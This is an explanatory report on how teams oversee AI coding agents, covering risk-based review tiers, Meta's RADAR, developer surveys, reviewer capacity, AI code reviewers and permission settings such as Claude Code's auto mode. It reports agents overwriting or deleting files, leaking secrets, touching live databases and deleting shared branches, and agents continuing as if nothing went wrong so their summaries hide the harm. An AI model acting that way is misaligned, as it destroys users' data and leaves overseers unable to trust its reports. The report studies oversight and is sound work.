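Here *t* is the share of wrong actions that the person looks at before the deadline, and *i* is the share of those that they recognise as wrong. *a* is the share of recognised errors that they are able and willing to stop. Suppose a tool at the shop will restore an old version in ten minutes unless the engineer on duty objects. If *t* is 0.7, *i* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.8, the veto stops 28% of wrong actions. A longer wait might raise *t* to 0.9, but the veto would still stop only 36%, because the engineer often can't tell a wrong action from a right one. If the engineer needs a manager's permission at three in the morning, *a* is close to zero and the veto stops almost no wrong actions.

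Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, use the term "hollow orchestrator" for someone who keeps the job title but can no longer follow the work they approve. They also draw on earlier accountability research, which found that people who know in advance that they will have to justify a decision tend to reason carefully, while people who answer for it only once the result is known tend to defend it. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend that developers answer for how they reviewed a change as well as for how it turned out. Their own survey did not test this advice.

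### Why teams sort changes by risk

Suppose agents at the shop open 200 pull requests a week and reviewers have 40 hours to read them. If the reviewers read everything, each change gets 12 minutes, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or alters how the shop charges cards. If they read nothing, the change to card charges goes live without human review. Alternatively, the team could let 120 low-risk changes merge after automatic checks and use the same 40 hours to give the 20 riskiest changes an hour each and the other 60 changes 20 minutes each.

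Code reviewers at Meta are under pressure. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a person had about twice as many significant lines as a year earlier, and that each developer made 51% more changes a month. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

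Teams can rate each change by the severity, reach and reversibility of its possible effects. Reversibility is easy to overestimate, because restoring old code doesn't recover money the faulty version paid out or recall e-mails it sent. Letting the worst rating set the minimum amount of oversight is safer than averaging the three, because a mild effect on one measure doesn't make a permanent loss of customer records acceptable.

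### A proposed scheme for regulated companies

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a scheme for banks and other regulated companies. It rates each coding task on four points: whether the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how close the code is to customers, whether the company can reverse it, and how sensitive the data are. Fixed rules then assign the task to one of three tiers.

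- In tier 1, a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code, and approves the deployment afterwards. Changing the threshold for approving loans belongs here.
- In tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves the deployment, for example of a new screen for bank transfers.
- In tier 3, the agent also deploys the code, and people step in only if monitoring finds a problem. Adding a field to an internal log is an example.

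Kang takes the idea of a "strategic" function from the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for work such as approving credit or withdrawals. Kang extends the same principle to AI that writes the code for these functions, an extension no regulator has endorsed.

The published rules also have gaps. The check for direct customer contact comes before the check for uncertain ratings, so an internal task with uncertain ratings goes to tier 1, while a customer-facing task with equally uncertain ratings goes to tier 2 and gets less oversight. This contradicts Kang's claim that greater risk never leads to less oversight. A purely internal job that permanently deletes staff records could reach tier 3, because personal data and irreversibility count only when a task affects customers indirectly. A company should fix these rules before adopting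 the scheme.

Nobody has tried the scheme in production. Kang estimates that it would preserve about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents. This central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks are in tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in tier 1 at 55%. A bank with a larger share of tier 1 work would lose more speed.

### Risk scores in use at large companies

Meta sorts code changes by risk with RADAR, a system that approves and merges some of them without prior human review. RADAR first excludes certain code and authors. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident in the live system. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. In some parts of the company, changes that an AI tool made from an approved set of instructions qualify if they are among the safest 50%, presumably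 because those tasks are narrower. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and rejects the change if it detects any sign of risk.

Approved AI-written changes wait for a set time before merging, so a person can still reject them (level 6). But RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so people can probably examine only a small share of them during the wait. Some human-written changes merge immediately, and people review them later.

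By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These results come from a working system, but most of the difference could exist because RADAR picks the safest changes to begin with.

That effect can be large. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes cause incidents, the 100 flagged changes include 6 of them and the other 900 include 4. The flagged changes cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, regardless of who reviews them. To find out whether human review would have made the selected changes even safer, Meta would have to randomly assign some of them to human reviewers.

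The one piece of evidence on that point is an expert review of the incidents from RADAR's changes. Judging by a tersely worded footnote, the experts seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This counts against the idea that human review would have helped, although the experts worked for the company and judged with hindsight. Meta also expanded the share of changes that could qualify from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues found no sign of harm, but they give only overall incident rates, not separate rates for before and after the expansion.

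Companies have also used risk scores to relax "code freezes", periods such as a holiday season when nobody may release changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where a freeze blocks every change although only about 5% cause incidents. On 2024 data held out for testing, the model flagged 78.8% of all risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky.

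If the test data contained the usual 5%, then out of 1,000 changes the model would flag about 43 for people to read and clear the other 957. About 11 of the cleared changes would still cause incidents. The shop would have to decide whether releasing the cleared changes during its busiest week is worth those 11 incidents. The researchers also found that counting changed lines made the predictions worse, so a team that sends only large changes to its senior reviewers may be sorting by the wrong measure.

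### A tool that learns when to ask

Fixed rules can annoy developers who trust an agent with some files but not others. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that learns from each developer's approvals and refusals. The developer can set firm limits, such as never editing a certain folder, and a program outside the AI model enforces them. For everything else, a small statistical model gives each proposed action a score based on 13 features, including the size of the change, its reach and earlier refusals. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note in the summary. The agent stopped to ask only when an action scored below 0.20.

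Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 edits using invented histories for two developers, one cautious and one permissive. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the edits. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked about two of the four, although its written instructions covered them all. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Each test ran only once and no real developers took part, so the results show little about how either tool would behave in daily work.

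By the paper's explanation of the signs of the published weights, the cautious history pushed the model towards approving risky types of change, while the permissive history pushed it away from approving them. This is the opposite of what each developer would want, though other features may have compensated. Hedwig also doesn't yet take into account whether an action is reversible. If a developer approves requests without reading them, the model will learn from those approvals as if they were real judgements.

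### How much autonomy developers would accept

Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They used three AI models to classify 1,535 written answers from 448 people on a five-level scale. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models' classifications.

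In the middle answer, AI does the work but a person must approve it before it takes effect, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. 74% of answers were at or below this level. In another 10%, developers let AI decide with an optional human veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. Developers gave AI the least freedom in design, planning and work with other people, such as mentoring. They gave it the most in testing, code review and security, possibly because checking is already part of that work.

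When developers felt more accountable for a task by one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary), their odds of letting AI produce the work instead of only suggesting it were 18% lower. One developer explained that in code review "marking my approval puts my name on it". But accountability did not clearly predict the overall level of automation they accepted, or whether they would let AI decide without approval. The estimates for letting AI produce the work and letting it decide without approval overlap, so accountability may matter about equally for both. Still, a company cannot assume that making people responsible for a result will lead them to keep control of the decision.

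By contrast, when a task took more mental effort, the odds that developers would let AI decide without their approval were 20% higher. A team under pressure may therefore give up decisions because it lacks time to make them, not because the tool has proved reliable enough to make them.

The factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted from AI, but adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. If each developer chooses the settings, similar changes to the shop's payment code could get very different amounts of oversight, which a shared rule for risky changes avoids.

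The survey measured what developers would accept, which may not be what is safe. They all worked at one company that encourages AI use, and the researchers left out 412 people who had written little or nothing. The answers probably date from July 2025, because the response counts match a Microsoft survey from that month that the same group used in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026). Coding agents have become much more common since then. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. In its own survey, from August and September 2026, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy were requests for clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects, much of which a team can provide without a better model.

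### What formal rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Once the duties for these systems take effect, providers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), overrule the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

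Coding agents are normally outside Article 14. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. A development tool could be covered by the list if a company uses it to evaluate developers' performance or to assign work based on their behaviour or personal traits. A defect sorter that only matches reports to parts of a program probably would not be. An agent also doesn't become high-risk because it writes a bank's AI credit-scoring system. Article 14 would apply to the finished scoring system and the people who oversee its use. Kang links tier 1 to Article 14, but a bank that applied the article to all its coding agents for that reason would be doing more than the law requires.

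In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the person who submits a change must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, according to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. AI tools must not send anything themselves or add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Maintainers, who decide what enters their part of the kernel, can reject AI-assisted work outright or ask for extra testing, according to the documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*.

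The rule depends heavily on honesty, because a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin offered to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. At first, contributors had to disclose AI use by naming the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the name with "LLM", arguing that naming products gave software companies free advertising. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines. A later version of the policy has no disclosure section but still makes the submitter responsible.

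A company can build its rules into the software that merges code, which makes them harder to ignore. RADAR cannot approve changes to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, so a person has to review them. It also accepts a human author's change only if the author is on an on-call rota, so somebody has to deal with the consequences. An earlier Meta system, covered in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), blocked changes above a risk threshold during code freezes, though managers could allow exceptions for a set of standard reasons. Developers could also edit a blocked change to lower its score. This is useful if the edit makes the change safer, but developers might only learn what the model doesn't detect.

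### A decision table for a payments team

The online shop's payments team might agree on these rules. Each row gives the rating for the decision that lets the change take effect.

| Change | Level allowed | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a receipt, except prices, tax and legal text | 7 | The tool merges and reports; the product owner sets its limits | A mistake does little harm and is quick to correct |
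| Security fix to an outside package | 6, after trial payments in a copy of the system | The tool, unless the developer on duty vetoes it within two working hours | Waiting leaves a known hole open, and the team can restore the old package |
| Restoring the previous version when payments fail | 7 | The tool acts; the operations engineer on duty can reverse it | Every minute costs sales, and the previous version has already worked |
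| New rule for refunds | 5 | The product owner approves the rule and a developer approves the merge | A misread rule can pass every test, and refunds are hard to recover |
| Rewriting payment records in the live database | 4 | A database engineer runs the command after the head of finance agrees | One mistake can affect every customer and may be permanent |

The riskiest point of application doesn't always get the lowest level of automation. Restoring an old version happens at runtime, where Feldt and colleagues expected mistakes to do the most harm, but a delay probably does more harm than an unnecessary restoration. If the new version has changed the database, however, the old code may not be able to read the new records, so the tool should drop to level 5 and ask the engineer.

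For the package update, the two-hour veto window runs only during working hours so it doesn't expire while the developer is asleep. The developer also needs to see the results of the trial payments and be able to stop the update without asking anyone. If the team can't arrange this, level 5 is a better choice because the update waits for approval instead of relying on a veto the developer may be unable to use.

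Kang's scheme would be stricter about receipts, since it requires a person to approve every deployment that customers see directly. A bank might reasonably prefer that, because a badly worded statement could mislead someone about a debt. For the shop, the reviewer's time is probably better spent on refunds.

Some pull requests will fit more than one row. If an agent changes the wording of a receipt and the refund rule together, the whole change should go through the stricter process, or the agent should split it. The team shouldn't let the agent choose the row. If the agent mistook a change to the refund rule for a change of wording, the pull request would bypass the product owner, the person most likely to notice the mistake.

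## Reviewing code that AI has written

Requiring a developer to approve every change to refunds protects customers only if the developer can recognise a bad change. Suppose the online shop wants to let customers claim a refund within 30 days of delivery, and a coding agent opens a pull request with the new rule. The reviewer has to establish four things before approving it.

- The change does what the product owner asked. Code that counts the 30 days from the order date would run without errors, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original request as well as the agent's summary.
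- Nothing else changed. The agent may also have edited a rounding function that invoices depend on.
- The change fails safely. If the payment provider doesn't respond, a second attempt must not pay the refund twice.
- Somebody can maintain it. A developer who has never seen the code has to be able to alter the rule next year.

A reviewer can settle few of these points by reading only the changed lines. A colleague who wrote the code can explain why it works as it does, but a developer who submits an agent's code may know little more about it than the reviewer. The agent can generate an explanation, but that may be wrong too.

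One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "my understanding of it is very surface level", when discussing code that the developer had not written. The same developer had spent a long time working out how to change even a font size. Others said they had to review everything again whenever an agent fixed one fault, because it might have changed other parts of the code too. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents by Shukla and colleagues, 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

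Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that review requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. The paper proposes that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI help, and that the research stop if they can't. The paper doesn't test this proposal. A reviewer at the shop could do something similar in five minutes by asking whoever submitted the refund rule to explain what happens when a payment fails.

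### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight.

Before giving an agent a task, developers controlled it through settings and standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the defaults. They also planned with the agent, for example by splitting a job into small pieces or writing the most important lines themselves.

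Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and finished quickly, which may not hold for agents that work for hours.

The developers talked most about reviewing code after the AI had written it, and how thoroughly they reviewed it depended on the work. One read and approved every line of code that other systems relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

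Many people took shortcuts in these reviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, which they consider necessary because of the amount of material, rather than lazy.

Some developers checked the agent's plan closely and assumed that the code followed it. This approach misses errors when the agent departs from the plan or when the plan is too vague to rule them out. For example, code that counts the 30 days from the wrong date would still match the plan "Allow refunds within 30 days."

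Reviewers may rely on passing tests because reading test results is much quicker than reading code. But the tests may be based on the same misreading of the request as the code, or there may be no test for a case such as a payment provider that doesn't respond. One developer argued that reviewers could ignore the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Even then, tests would not show whether anyone could maintain the code.

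Developers skimmed function names, summaries and diagrams for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but is unlikely to reveal a "less than" sign that should be "less than or equal to", or a safety check that the agent removed.

One developer shipped an agent-written feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Judging code by whether it looks right fails when plausible code breaks a rule that only a specialist would know. Another developer was more confident when two agents agreed, but two models can make the same mistake, as Churilov's five models did when they invented the same package names.

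Interviews cannot show how many faults these shortcuts let through. The participants were also heavy users at well-funded companies, and the researchers expect less experienced developers to have more difficulty. A shortcut can be sensible for a prototype that nobody will depend on, but the reviewer has to read the code for the refund rule.

### When output doubles and review time does not

When agents write more code, the time available to review each change shrinks quickly. In a study of 802 developers at one software company, He and colleagues found that among the 564 who were active in at least three months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused only part of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is that a developer's use of AI multiplied output by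 1.46.

In an invented example, the shop has ten reviewers who can each spend an hour a day on review.

Minutes per change = reviewers × minutes each ÷ changes

With 28 changes a day, each change gets 600 ÷ 28, or about 21 minutes. At 2.09 times the volume, there are about 59 changes, and each gets about 10 minutes. The changes may also be longer, as they were at the company, where the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. If the shop's typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines too, the time per line would fall from about 37 seconds to 10.

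As the workload at the company grew, the median reviewer roughly doubled the number of pull requests they approved without comment, while still leaving written comments on about three a month. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge, even after adjusting for author, month and size.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, although He and colleagues describe the merge and revert rates as stable. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality whether it rises or falls, because the company had changed how it approved code.

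The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge. It can be broken into three parts:

Revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that the team reverses

Suppose 4% of the shop's changes are faulty, people notice half of those, and the team reverts half of the ones noticed and fixes the rest with new code. The revert rate is then 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and people still notice half, but the team reverts only a quarter of those, the rate is still 1%. The team could end up reverting a smaller share if developers build on new code so quickly that removing it would break something else.

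A flat revert rate is therefore evidence against a surge of obvious faults, but only weak evidence against a refund rule that is wrong for a few customers or code that nobody can maintain. The study also found that pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This doesn't show that AI-written code was reverted less often, because the label identifies who wrote the revert, not who wrote the faulty code it removed.

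### What happens to agent-written pull requests

Studies of public projects generally find that people accept agents' work less often than other people's, but the gap varies widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that popular projects merged 61% of 11,048 closed agent-written pull requests.

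A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding a fault in it. In the 2025 study, most rejections had other causes, such as another developer having already made the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Ehsani and colleagues, who found that most rejected agent pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work or failed automatic checks. It also cites Hindi and colleagues, who found that most rejected agent pull requests closed without any comment on the code.

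Who submits the code also matters. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest association with merging, for both people and agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a project where developers merged a deletion meant to make the program faster when it was submitted under a person's name, while the same deletion stalled under a bot's account.

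In five projects from that study, people merged 41% of the agents' performance fixes and 80% of the human ones. When someone other than the author had approved a fix, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. Without such approval, people merged 12% of agent fixes and 61% of human fixes, mostly because human authors merged their own. Part of the gap may therefore come from who is allowed to merge their own work.

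It is harder to establish how often people examine agents' code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. A person took part in reviewing only about 16%. The comparison with human-written code in the same projects suggests that these figures do not reflect neglect of AI-written code.

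| In the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Any review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| People's comments that were instructions to an AI tool | 26% | 2% |

People took part about equally often, so much of the shortfall in the full sample comes from projects that review little in general. But their comments differed. About a quarter of those on agents' work told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a failed check. Some of the rest were brief, such as "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much code people examined.

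Code that people and AI wrote together also got little review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests of this kind had no review or comment from anyone but the submitter. Contributors with little previous work on the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Some of these changes may have been trivial, but a team would normally want to look more closely at work from people who know the code least.

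*On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that 54.9% of merged agent-assisted pull requests went in exactly as first submitted, and that the figure for human ones was similar. Evidence on what happens to the code later is mixed. A study by Popescu and colleagues, cited by He et al., found that developers rewrote or removed agent-written code more often than human-written code. An experiment by Borg and colleagues, also cited by He et al., found no sign that code written with AI help was harder for other developers to extend.

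### Whether reviewers find planted defects

A direct test would be to plant known faults in code, tell only some reviewers that AI wrote it, and count how many faults each group finds. Two recent experiments came close, but neither reported those counts.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or how many comments they left. Some engineers left no comments on faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one.

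Engineers rated the same code higher when it was labeled as a principal engineer's work than as a beginner's, though the author's rank did not change how many comments they left. An agent's code could therefore seem safer than it is if a senior developer submits it.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the output of an invented AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer for the more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change.

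The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether participants found them. Looking longer may help, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work that linked time spent looking at faulty code with finding more bugs. Participants may also have looked longer because they were reading the label, which included the request given to the tool. Fourteen of them used that request in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Attaching the original request to each pull request is an easy way to give reviewers the same help.

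Participants in both experiments worked on a few short files in a quiet setting, so the results cannot show how well people review a pull request after dozens of others that week. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias in reviewing AI-written code as research that is still needed.

### AI reviewers as a first pass

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they have improved quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers had later confirmed. Half of the bugs had been found in review before the merge, and the other half only afterwards.

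The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped. The result for escaped bugs matters most to a team that already reviews its code, because it suggests that an AI reviewer could catch many bugs that people miss.

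Yang and colleagues also report that people and the AI together would find 82.1% of the bugs. They built the test so that people had found every bug in one half and none in the other. The combined figure is therefore 50% plus the AI's 64.2% of the other 50%. It doesn't measure how well people review code when they can see an AI's comments.

The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes meant to fix other bugs, and on faults not visible in the changed lines. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from a company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of a change, which is a particular concern when another agent wrote the description. Many of the changes predate coding agents, so the results may not apply to AI-written code.

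An AI reviewer cannot check a rule that it doesn't know. In a very small test, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions. The share of AI reviews that caught the bug ranged from 0% to 100% across the functions, depending on how easily the reviewer could infer the rule from the code. In one case, all five reviews raised an unrelated concern and missed a wrong interest-rate calculation. Someone would likewise need to tell the shop's AI reviewer that the 30 days start at delivery.

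Even a reviewer that catches nearly every defect is less useful to a team if it often rejects sound changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with defects planted in scientific code. Depending on the model, the AI reviewer caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects (46) but also rejected the most sound changes (40).

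Suppose the shop used a reviewer with those highest rates, and 5% of its changes were faulty. Of 1,000 changes, the reviewer would reject 49 of the 50 faulty ones and about 551 of the 950 sound ones. Only about 8% of its rejections would be correct, and developers might soon stop taking them seriously.

An AI reviewer's verdict can also contradict its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku at one setting accepted 28 wrong patches, although 16 of the 28 reviews named the defect. If a team's merging tool acts only on the verdict, nobody may see the warning.

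The evidence that AI comments help human reviewers is less encouraging than the detection rates. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. The study may have used weaker models than today's. Still, time savings are hard to get, probably because reviewers have to judge each finding. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review, so if each takes a minute to judge, only four of the ten minutes per change are left for reading the code. It may help if reviewers read the request and the riskiest part of the change before the AI's findings, so that the findings don't determine where they look.

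### Making the work fit the time

The shop would need about 21 reviewers instead of ten to spend the original 21 minutes on each of 59 changes a day. Instead of hiring, it could make changes smaller, match the depth of review to each change's risk, agree on the plan earlier or limit how much the agents produce.

**Smaller changes** are easier to understand. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the odds that an AI reviewer found a bug fell by about 41% with each standard-deviation increase in the size of the change, measured on a logarithmic scale. But splitting changes can leave less time for reading the code, because the reviewer has to learn the purpose of each piece. If that takes three minutes per change, 59 changes use 177 of the 600 minutes. Splitting each in half raises this to 354 minutes and leaves 42% less time for reading. Splitting works best when each piece makes sense by itself,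 such as a change to the refund rule and a separate change to the refund page.

**Review by risk** saves the most time. If 31 of the 59 daily changes merge after automatic checks, the other 28 can get 21 minutes each again. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes having an AI review each change first, after which a named person decides whether it also needs a human reader. The danger is that a risky change may be rated as safe. Over a month of 22 working days, about 680 changes would merge without a human reader. If one in 200 of those was riskier than it seemed, that would include three or four risky changes.

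**Agreeing on the plan earlier** can prevent a misunderstanding that is hard to spot in finished code. The product owner can correct "30 days from the order" in one sentence before the agent writes anything. Whether this saves time depends on how often it prevents a second review:

Planning saves time when *P* < *d* × *T*

Planning saves time when it takes less time than the repeat reviews it prevents. If a five-minute discussion reduces repeat reviews from five in ten changes to one in ten, it prevents an average of 0.4 reviews per change, so it saves time when a full review takes more than 12.5 minutes. It would save time on a change to the refund rule but add time to a change to a receipt's wording. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought early planning was worthwhile, but nobody measured how much review it saved them. The reviewer still has to check that the code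 follows the plan.

**A cap on output** is the only one of the four options that guarantees time to read every change. At 28 changes a day, each change gets 21 minutes, but the shop gives up all the extra output. A cap of 40 would give each change 15 minutes. Security fixes need an exemption, because a known vulnerability would otherwise stay open while its fix waited for review. The shop should also cap changed lines, or developers could meet the limit by putting more into each pull request.

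The company that He and colleagues studied pushed for more output by setting a target for merged pull requests that didn't measure review. The researchers recommend that any target for output be accompanied by targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. At the shop, agents could stop opening new pull requests whenever the queue would take more than two days to read. Developers would then have a reason to clear the oldest changes before asking for more.

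## Approving an agent's actions while it works

While the online shop's agent builds the refund rule, it might run a command to empty a table of test orders. If the table actually holds real orders, the pull request won't show that they were deleted, because the new code is the same either way. A reviewer could read every line, find the refund rule correct and merge it without learning that the orders are gone.

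Teams therefore need a separate check on what an agent does while it works. The usual check is action approval, in which a person permits a single step, such as running a command. But people who have to approve many mostly harmless requests tend to pay less attention to each one, a decline called approval fatigue.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the code

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports about coding agents and the files on their users' machines. In 207 of these, an agent did harm or somebody demonstrated an attack. Where the reports gave details, 44% of cases involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached files outside the project, where a code reviewer wouldn't look, and in 40% the user could not fully recover the data. In 68%, the agent carried on as if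 nothing had gone wrong, so its final summary would not have warned anyone.

People are more likely to report a disaster than a small mistake, so these percentages don't show how often agents do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes less dramatic cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are separate lines of work on the code. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. When a user asked a third agent to "cancel my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

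### The settings on offer

Most coding agents offer some of these four approval settings. The table gives each setting's level of automation for running one command, assuming the tool shows the user what it ran.

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The agent waits until a person approves | 5 |
| Allow listed commands | Commands on a list run at once, and the agent asks about the rest | 7 if listed, otherwise 5 |
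| Automatic check | A separate AI model allows or blocks the command | 7 |
| Ask nothing | The command runs | 7 |

The last two settings share a level because neither lets a person decide beforehand whether an action runs, although only one of them has a check. The ten-level scale measures only people's control, so a team also has to consider what else could stop a bad command.

Tools also differ in what they let an agent do by default. Zhong and colleagues compared the rules that six tools apply when the agent reads or changes files with built-in functions. Shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start any program, follow separate rules.

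| Tool | Inside the project folder | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before changing files | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before changing files | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before changing files | Refuses |

Claude Code's row describes manual approval, but most users no longer start in that mode. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans. According to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283. The handbook also notes that a project's own settings file cannot switch on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. This restriction protects developers who download a project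 from a stranger.

A list of allowed commands works well if each entry is narrow, such as a single code-formatting program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any code in a particular programming language, which covers almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

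In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block them. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

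### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because of an experiment that compared auto mode's check with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

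Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

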